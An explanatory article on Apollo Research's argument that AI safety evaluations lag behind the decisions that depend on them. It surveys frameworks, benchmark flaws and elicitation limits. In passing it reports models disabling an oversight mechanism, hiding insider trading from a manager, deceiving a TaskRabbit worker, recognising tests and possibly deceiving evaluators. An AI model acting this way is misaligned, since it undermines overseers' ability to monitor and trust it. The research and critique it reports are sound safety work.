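# The evals gap: Apollo Research's argument that AI safety tests lag behind the decisions that rely on them

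## What Apollo Research argued, and what depended on the tests

The "evals gap" is the difference between the safety tests needed to make rigorous statements about advanced AI models and those that exist. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, set out the idea in a short post, *The Evals Gap*, on 11 November 2024. Apollo worried that companies and lawmakers had begun to base large decisions on these tests before anyone had built enough good ones.

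An eval, short for evaluation, is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Apollo used the word for safety tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, separates a model's capabilities from its propensities. A capability test might check whether a model can finish, unaided, a programming job that takes a person a working day. A propensity test might check whether the model lies to its user when lying would help it finish a task.

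Testing for capabilities and testing for propensities call for different methods. Capability testers look for the most a model can do when a determined person uses it, so one clear success is enough. One instance of a behaviour shows much less about a propensity, because testers need to know how often the behaviour occurs in conditions like those of real use. Propensities can also make capability tests unreliable. Apollo Research pointed out in *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) that a model able to deceive its testers could do so while they were measuring something else, such as its skill at hacking.

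### From a test result to a decision

Since 2023, several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Most of these frameworks rely on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company will add certain safeguards or withhold the model.

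Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revised its framework less than four weeks before Apollo's post. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company took the idea from laboratory biosafety levels, as it explained in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). All its models were then at ASL-2. One threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

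Anthropic first ran a preliminary check. A full assessment was required if a new model's gains on automated tests were equal to a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. In the full assessment, staff mapped the likely routes to harm and ran evals meant to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also tried to draw those skills out with the resources of a realistic attacker, and forecast what further training might add. ASL-2 stayed in place if the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judged the evidence strong enough. Otherwise, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and move to ASL-3, with stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state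 attackers.

Anthropic had to add safeguards unless it could show that a model was comfortably below the danger threshold. In principle, this protects against weak tests, because a poor eval should fail to make that case and so lead the company to add safeguards. Something like this happened in 2025, when, as Bengio and colleagues report, several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the rule depends on evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, which evals are bad at providing, and two of the company's own officers judged whether that evidence was good enough.

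### The argument in five premises

Apollo wrote its post as a call to action and did not number its claims. Laid out in order, they are these:

1. High-stakes decisions about AI models rest on evals.
2. The existing evals are too few and too weak to support those decisions.
3. Policymakers and companies overestimate how many good evals exist and underestimate how long they take to build.
4. Decision-makers will not wait for better evals. They will use whatever they have.
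5. More resources, people and time can close the gap.

Apollo concluded that closing the gap was urgent, and expected it to widen if nobody acted.

The claim that decisions rest on evals has the best support. Besides Anthropic's policy, Apollo Research pointed to the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the EU's AI Act and the US executive order then in force. Under OpenAI's framework, the company could deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. It rated its o1-preview model medium and released it, though Apollo noted that no outsider had verified the rating. Bengio and colleagues write, a little more cautiously, that major release decisions "partially rely" on evals. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the stronger claim that companies typically assess risk only by comparing eval results with capability thresholds. Both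 can be true if companies estimate danger mainly from evals but also consider other things, such as the quality of the safeguards, when deciding whether to release a model.

Apollo gave three technical reasons for the shortage of evals, which were narrow coverage, doubtful validity, and the lack of a reliable way to bring out everything a model can do. It also gave a practical reason, that a single good suite of evals can take a small research team months. Apollo reported a consensus among developers, outside evaluators, academics and government institutes that there were far fewer evals than any given risk required. According to a footnote, this was Apollo's interpretation of conversations it had held, not a finding from structured interviews. The consensus is therefore informed testimony, and readers can't check who agreed or how strongly.

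Apollo also builds and sells evals, and its first recommendation is to pay people to build them, so it has a clear commercial interest in the argument. But the post admits, against that interest, that Apollo had found it hard to draw clear conclusions from its own tests of o1-preview or to make concrete recommendations to the developer.

The remaining premises have weaker support. Apollo said it was concerned that policymakers overestimate the supply of tests, but it offered no survey or example. Its prediction that decisions will be made before the tests are ready is plausible, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, a pressure that Bengio and colleagues also describe. But the prediction leaves out the option in Anthropic's policy, which is to decide on time and treat the missing evidence as a reason for stronger safeguards. Apollo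 also called all the problems solvable with enough resources, yet the same post described bringing out a model's full ability as an unsolved research question. Money can pay for research on that question but may not produce an answer.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Ten months earlier, Apollo Research's complaint had been mainly about rigour. Its post *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*, published on 22 January 2024, described three stages that a technical field passes through, using aviation as the model.

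| Stage | State of the field | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Few agreed practices; researchers are still defining basic terms | Early 20th century: pioneers try to get planes to fly reliably at all |
| Maturing | Informal agreement on norms, too loose for comprehensive laws | About 1920 to 1950, including the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of an international aviation body in 1944 |
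| Mature | Formal standards, statistical confidence, defined consequences for each result | After about 1960 |

Apollo placed evals for dangerous capabilities near the start of the path to a mature field. It argued that practitioners in a mature field could say exactly what a test measures, how much of the possible range of inputs it covers, whether a second run gives the same result, and how well results on today's systems predict results on later ones. They might even offer a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome has a probability below 1 in 10,000 in normal use. Only then would evals be "ready for law", able to survive a challenge from a company with a lot of money at stake.

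The aviation comparison is useful, but it does not quite support waiting for the field of AI testing to mature before legislating. By Apollo's dates, the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act more than thirty years before aviation reached its mature stage, and regulators and engineers developed the standards together. They could also learn from a steady supply of accidents, whereas testing an AI model for weapons assistance is meant to prevent the harm that would provide such data.

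By June 2024 Apollo was using the phrase "evaluation gap" to describe how the development of tests for new AI abilities lagged behind AI progress. The phrase appeared in its list of policy positions, which opened with the view that evals alone are not enough to assure safety. Apollo also wanted several layers of protection, and it wanted test results linked to records of real incidents so that governments could see which tests had failed to give warning. The November post still held this view but gave it less emphasis, and added the claim about the quantity of evals.

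### Two tests that the rules required and nobody had

Apollo gave two examples of rules that depended on missing tests. One was the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, puts a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" category if it has "high impact capabilities" according to appropriate technical tools and benchmarks. Providers of such models have extra duties. When Apollo wrote, nobody had specified the capabilities or the benchmarks, and Apollo complained that evaluators would have to guess.

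This example is weaker than it looks in the post, because Apollo quoted only the opening of the article. Under the second paragraph, a model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. Officials could therefore classify models without the missing test, using computing power as a stand-in for ability.

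Using a compute threshold in place of capability tests also has problems. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's later safety code had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to some 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that accompanies the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. Someone then has to measure the model's capabilities, and the tests for that are still lacking.

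Apollo's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service. It proposes a test based on the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Testers would run a model on existing benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, then combine the scores using weights from principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many correlated measurements into a few underlying ones. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its combined score reached a threshold set from a reference model, for which the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model that did badly on individual benchmarks could skip the rest. The worked example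 covers four benchmarks and more than 30 models, and the study recommends an update every six months.

The proposal would measure general ability and leave other tests to measure danger. It does not bind the Commission, and the text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026 keeps the 10^25 figure and names no benchmark.

The EU has been more specific about procedure. Its Code of Practice of 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and more than two dozen had signed by that December. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that every signatory must address: weapons of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear kinds, loss of control, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, according to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories must:

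- run evals that are at least state of the art;
- define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached;
- leave a safety margin for error, including the chance that testers failed to bring out the model's full ability;
- go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable.

They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exceptions, which apply when a model has already been proven comparably safe or when the provider has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models with fines.

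All of this increases the demand for evals without supplying any. A "state of the art" standard also requires only what the field can currently do, so a company can meet it with weak tests if nobody has better ones. However, requiring a measurable tier above the current model is an advance, because the lack of one was the problem in Apollo's other example.

That example came from Anthropic, whose October 2024 policy required a follow-up assessment of any model that crossed an ASL-3 threshold, to confirm that it did not need ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic had committed to this assessment before writing the ASL-4 thresholds. Apollo Research inferred that a full set of ASL-4 evals could not yet exist, though some of the parts did. It said it meant no particular criticism of Anthropic and welcomed the company's openness. That openness somewhat weakens the claim about overestimation, at least for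 Anthropic, because the company knew what it lacked and had published the fact.

Within seven months, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a higher weapons threshold, for a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and a higher research threshold, for one that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic had yet to specify the details of the ASL-4 safeguards, and it reorganised the policy again in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Writing a threshold is also easier than testing whether a model has reached it. To test whether a model helps a state's weapons scientists, an evaluator needs some idea of what such scientists can do without it, and few evaluators can find out.

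### A second meaning of "evaluation gap"

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase differently, to mean that a model's results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

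Apollo compared the tests people need with the tests they have, while Bengio and colleagues compare test results with what happens after release. The ideas overlap, since Apollo counted quality as well as quantity and wanted evals to predict real situations. But a laboratory could have one problem without the other. It could have a good, predictive test for hacking and none for biological weapons, which is a shortage in Apollo's sense. Or it could have a test for every risk on its list and find that users bring out behaviour that none of the tests predicted. Building more tests is the natural response to the shortage, but evaluators also need to study models in use to address the failure of prediction.

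The distinction matters when assessing support for Apollo's thesis. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, describes an emerging consensus that the gap needs closing promptly. The article does not mention Apollo. It takes the term from the Safety Report, in the sense of tests that fail to anticipate real-world performance, so the consensus it describes is about prediction. The Safety Report is not wholly separate from Apollo, because Charlotte Stix of Apollo belonged to its writing group and Hobbhahn was among its informal reviewers.

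## Why the available tests fell short

Apollo's three technical complaints, about coverage, validity and bringing out a model's full ability, apply even to the tests that evaluators already had.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant threat scenarios and uses that a set of evals tests. Apollo Research wrote that the evals for any given risk were a spot check rather than a rigorous assessment.

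Suppose a criminal could use a model to break into a company's network in fifty ways, and evaluators have tests for four of them. If the model succeeds at any of the four, the evaluators have found a danger, but if it fails at all four, they have learned little about the other forty-six. They could generalise from a random sample, but test builders have reason to pick the scenarios that are easiest to set up and score. Each scenario has the same problem, because users can word a request in many ways. In its January 2024 post, Apollo Research gave the example of an eval that uses one prompt and no paraphrases, which has almost no coverage.

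In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured what public benchmarks cover. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of academic and professional exam questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias. They had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested, from a list of 22 in the EU's Code of Practice. They chose Gemini because it agreed best with human experts on a sample of 597 questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

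| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Handling images, audio and other media | 9,502 |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
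| Control of physical systems | 277 |
| Use of tools and computers | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 15 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight; copying or improving itself; AI research; colluding with other AIs; conflict with other AIs | 0 each |

A question can count in more than one row. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the code's four main risks. By their count, 88.2% of the questions related to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to weapons, 0.8% to hacking and 0.4% to loss of control.

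Even the large figures overstate what the benchmarks test. The questions counted under manipulation are mostly about hallucination and bias, and most of the hallucination questions are MMLU exam questions, where any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment test knowledge of ethical theories.

The very small figures are also less certain than they look. If the AI judge's count of 17 weapons questions is right, a sample of 597 would most likely have contained none of them, so the judge's good agreement with experts on that sample is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rarest categories. Prandi and colleagues also left out tests of coding and a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. Including them might have raised the counts for AI research and for weapons.

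Prandi and colleagues also did not study the private safety evals that companies run themselves or commission from groups such as Apollo and METR, another evaluator. They reply that evidence the public can't see is itself a gap in accountability. That is a fair criticism of the system, but it doesn't show how much the private tests cover. Their study is good evidence that a company could not satisfy the EU's code with these six benchmarks. The main support for Apollo's claim about specialised safety evals is still the testimony of the people who build them.

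### Validity and the repeated repair of SWE-bench

A test is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. Apollo's main example of how hard this is to achieve was SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems drawn from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Evaluators used it to compare models' programming skill, but also as a proxy for a model's ability to act alone and to speed up AI research, which most safety frameworks list as dangers.

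OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench is scored. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before a human fixed it. The model writes its own fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works and whether it breaks anything else. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, and some descriptions left out details that the tests required. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

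The checked version lasted about eighteen months. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test, for instance, required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

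The audit also found errors that pushed scores up. The problems and their solutions are public, and some of them were in the models' training data. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one human-written fix exactly, and models from Anthropic and Google also recalled solutions in detail. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

These errors don't cancel out. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might score only about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%, and near that ceiling a higher score may reflect memorized answers more than skill. The direction of an error also matters for safety, because a company may miss a capability threshold if it underestimates a model, or add unnecessary safeguards if it overestimates one.

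OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro. The company later audited that set in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on the public part of the set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the problems were sound, the best model must have passed some broken ones. One likely reason is that some tests were too lenient to detect an incomplete fix.

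OpenAI warned that flaws like these can distort safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. It also reported that AI agents now make the flaws easier to find, which somewhat supports Apollo's view that more effort can produce better tests. But even a flawless SWE-bench would measure only how well a model repairs existing software, and AI research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running.

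An older problem was that small changes in a prompt could change scores a great deal. In January 2024 Apollo Research cited 2023 experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which the format of the prompt alone changed the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had seen changes of about 5 points from edits such as labelling the answers (1) instead of (A). Those models are now several generations old, and current ones may be less sensitive, but the results show why a score needs a margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on AI evaluation and safety by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

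### A challenge to Apollo's own field

Tests of propensities are harder to validate than tests of programming. Apollo specialises in propensities and is best known for testing whether models scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues argued that much research on scheming was not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests AI models.

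They compared the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers then were impressed by moments such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

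Summerfield and colleagues saw the same reliance on striking anecdotes in research on AI scheming. For example, people often repeat that GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. They less often mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also complained that studies lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models as if they had human intentions.

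Summerfield and colleagues took one of their examples from a 2024 Apollo study. The researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The models then came across information that their developers wanted something else, and had a chance to disable an oversight mechanism, which some did. Apollo called this scheming, but the models may simply have been obeying their first instruction. Summerfield and colleagues proposed testing the same conflict with a harmless story. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then inform it that another is better. If the model wavers there too, Apollo's result may show only how models handle conflicting instructions.

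This criticism weakens claims about propensity more than claims about capability. A test in which a model disables oversight under heavy pressure shows that the model can do so, but not how often it would in ordinary use. Apollo's researchers sometimes made this distinction themselves. When they showed a model trading on inside information and then hiding this from its manager, they called the result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. Summerfield and colleagues welcomed such caveats but noted that others tend to drop them when citing the work.

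The critique drew a mixed response. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, reported that some people privately thought it missed the point. Mayne also set out the defence that "scary demos" attract money and talent to AI safety even if they exaggerate a particular threat. Mayne thought this was probably true, but argued that exaggeration would damage the field's credibility, pull resources towards the threats with the best demonstrations, and make progress harder to measure. Even if a demonstration helps to raise money, it can still be a poor guide to whether a company should release a model.

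### Elicitation, and why failure does not prove inability

A model can also fail a sound test that it is able to pass if evaluators don't draw out its full ability. Drawing it out, through prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation. Apollo Research wrote that evaluators had no principled way to measure how much effort they had put into elicitation, and no way to set a justified upper bound on a model's ability.

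Apollo compared the problem to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Developers look for jailbreaks before release, but users had still found them in almost every recent model within hours or days. Similarly, a few evaluators with limited time have to predict what far more users will manage to do with a model.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) show how much elicitation can matter. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. The model solved about 33% of the problems, compared with 62.2% with the best public scaffold. An evaluator who used only the simple scaffold would have reported about half of what the model could do. Some of that gain may not carry over to other tasks, because the best scaffolds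 often build in knowledge of the benchmark.

Even if elicitation never improves, repeated failures set only a loose upper limit on a model's ability. Suppose a model makes 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task and fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success is at most about 1% per attempt.

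That still allows up to about 10,000 expected successes in a million attempts. The evaluators would need about 30,000 failures in a row to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000. The calculation also applies only to the task, prompts and tools they used, so the limit might not hold if someone found a better way to elicit the ability.

### Can evals work even in principle?

On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, the commenter jbash challenged Apollo's post, asking why Apollo was sure that effective evals could exist even in principle. Jbash suspected that Apollo believed this because it wanted such evals so badly (*All of jbash's Comments + Replies*).

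Another commenter objected that black-box tests, which look only at a model's inputs and outputs, cannot prove that a model is unable to do something. To show that no future elicitation method could bring out an ability, evaluators would need a scientific understanding of AI that nobody has. Better tests might let experts judge that the probability of a catastrophe was acceptably low, but this commenter would not call that a solution. *The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that such tests are not sufficient without further assumptions.

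Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn agreed that strict guarantees were out of reach and defended a weaker aim. Evaluators could forecast a range for what a model might do if, for example, a determined person later spent $1 million on improving its performance. If the top of the 95% range crossed an agreed threshold, the developer would have to treat the model as more dangerous. Evaluators would also track the errors in their earlier forecasts and adjust for them. Hobbhahn admitted to jbash that the case for optimism was not conclusive and rested partly on a sense that the field could make progress through many fairly simple experiments with quick results.

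This reply answers the logical objection by redefining success as a small, stated probability of failure, a standard that engineers in many fields accept. But a forecast of that probability is only as reliable as its track record. To build that record safely, evaluators have to forecast less dangerous skills and assume that the dangerous ones follow a similar pattern.

Thomas Kwa, who had just done a work trial at METR but was giving a personal view, suggested testing whether such forecasts were possible by fitting scaling laws, formulas for how one quantity changes as another grows. These would relate dangerous behaviour, or early signs of it, to the quality of elicitation, the computing power used in training and the time a model spent thinking. This requires a measure of elicitation effort, and ten months earlier Apollo Research had proposed using the amount of computation needed to make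 a behaviour first appear.

Kwa wrote that if better elicitation brings steadily smaller gains, evaluators can extrapolate and set a rough upper bound on what a model can do. If a new method sometimes makes a model ten times better, they can't, and AI developers should proceed more cautiously. Kwa leaned towards the first possibility but said that nobody yet knew. The jump from 33% to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show which is right, because the lower figure came from a deliberately simple scaffold, and the first possibility was about models that people had already tested well.

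### How Apollo's forecasts turned out

Three months after the post, Apollo staff published forecasts that others could check. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting how well the best models would score on a benchmark. The method they chose has two steps:

*z* = *at* + *b*

*y* = σ(*cz* + *d*)

Here *t* is a model's release date and *z* is its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers. The predicted benchmark score is *y*. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1, and the researchers estimated *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from earlier models.

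They tested the method on 38 existing models by fitting it to the older ones and predicting the newer ones. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions made directly from the release date. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would forecast several years ahead.

The researchers predicted that in January 2026 models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones. In February, OpenAI reported that the record was 80.9%. The 87% forecast was therefore about six points too high, well within the method's typical error. The researchers had expected it to be too low, because their method did not account for new models that reason at length before answering.

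This is a weaker success than it seems. Flawed problems would limit a model that had not seen the answers to roughly 84%, which is below the forecast, and contamination had raised the scores of models that had seen them. The benchmark was no longer a reliable measure by the time the forecast came due, so the result doesn't show whether the forecast was right about programming ability.

Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the human expert baseline on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Someone who followed Hobbhahn's approach of planning for the cautious end of the range would have had to be ready by August 2025, sixteen months before the central estimate.

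These forecasts also don't address the question in the LessWrong dispute. They predict how successive models will score, but setting an upper bound requires predicting how much more a given model could do with better elicitation. The forecasts for the best scaffolds could not be used to test Kwa's proposal because they combined results from many different designs, with no common measure of the effort behind each.

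## Whether the gap has widened since 2024

Apollo Research gave three reasons to expect the evals gap to grow. A model that can do more things needs more tests, harder abilities need more elaborate tests, and higher stakes put more pressure on the results. By December 2026, the first two had largely held true for the abilities that most worry safety researchers, while the third had appeared in a quieter form than Apollo described. Models also often recognise when they are being tested, a problem that Apollo's post left out and that has since become serious.

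### More abilities to test

Apollo illustrated its first reason with GPT-4, which people could use for far more purposes than GPT-2. A later example is the ability to operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February, describes a small pilot of safety tests for this kind of use. The testers found kinds of misuse that were rare or absent in text conversations. In one case, the model entered instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. The older Opus 4.5 behaved similarly, so the weakness existed before the tests that found it.

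More capable models also take more work to test. If a model cannot do basic virology, testers can rule out a whole family of threats with one simple test. Once it can, they have to examine each route to harm separately. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks in a set of short computational biology tests, so the company could no longer cite failure on them as reassurance.

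### What harder tests cost

Apollo's second reason was that evaluators could once test most relevant behaviour with questions and answers, but they need long, complex tasks to test models that act on their own. METR's experience supports this.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the group's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of software tasks and uses the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one in two. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and the model may finish them much faster. The tasks are mostly well-specified problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

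This method needs tasks that models fail. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the larger suite "now nearly saturated". Opus 4.6 completed more than 80% of the tasks. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, but it failed so few long tasks that the true figure could have been much higher. The newsletter Understanding AI gave the 95% confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours.

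The next model was even harder to measure. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but the news site The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take that long. In May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Estimates from a saturated suite also depend more on statistical choices. In March METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, and estimated horizons 28% to 47% longer. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to what a particular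 model can do, which is what safety thresholds depend on.

Longer tasks would help, but METR's method depends on how long people take to complete them. Suppose METR added 50 tasks of 32 hours each and had two people complete each one. That would take 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one specialist. At an assumed $300 an hour, it would cost $960,000, not counting task design or failed attempts. The same plan with one-hour tasks would take 100 hours and cost $30,000.

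The cost of human attempts therefore rises in proportion to task length. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that the best models could complete doubling every four months. If evaluators kept up with that rate and paid people to do every task, the cost per task would grow eightfold each year.

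Tests also take time to run. METR makes six attempts at each task, checks for cheating, and typically needs at least one to two weeks per model. In mid-2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had not published a time horizon.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Estimating human times is cheaper than paying people to work for weeks, but it adds uncertainty. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the time horizons would shift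 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### How much saturation matters

Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, argued on the group's podcast that saturation is less alarming than it looks. Tom Adamczewski, who develops new benchmarks there, accepted that benchmarks were becoming more expensive, but argued that knowing what AI can do also becomes more valuable as AI grows more powerful, so the benefits may keep pace with the costs. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, suggested comparing the cost with AI companies' revenue. He also pointed to GPQA, a set of hard science questions from late 2023, which he said lasted about two years even though a new kind of model, trained to reason at length, arrived in the meantime.

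The MirrorCode benchmark tests whether a model can rebuild a program by reading its documentation and trying out the original, without seeing the source code. Adamczewski had meant it to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before Epoch released it. Burnham thought even a benchmark saturated on release was useful because it showed how far AI had come.

That is a good answer for someone who wants to follow AI progress. It helps much less if a company needs to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a saturated test can no longer support that claim. Epoch has a stronger case on money. A million dollars is a lot for an academic group but very little for a company that trains frontier models, and Apollo had argued all along that more resources would help.

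Epoch also expects AI to speed up the building of benchmarks. When pressed, Adamczewski guessed that AI had doubled the speed of this work, but he stressed that people are bad at estimating such things. Doubling the speed would offset only one doubling in task length, which takes about four months at the rate above, although the speed-up should grow as models improve.

AI also seems to help more with programming a test than with deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evals and had its researchers score the results. Newsroom America reported that none of the designs was useful. Burnham had seen something similar when Epoch was collecting unsolved mathematics problems for a benchmark. The bottleneck was thinking of suitable problems, and AI was not very good at that.

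A broader survey gives a less bleak picture than METR's suite. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, which leaves 31 with moderate saturation or less. They calculated a saturation index, *S*, for each benchmark from the scores of the best model, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*

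*S* = exp(−*R*²)

*SE* is the difference that chance alone might typically produce. *S* is close to 1 when the leading models are too close to tell apart, and Akhtar and colleagues counted 0.7 or more as high.

The total of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated chance differences. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from distorting the results. For a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, their method gives an *S* of about 0.86, which is high. Counting all 400 questions gives about 0.05, which is low. When they tested this choice, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

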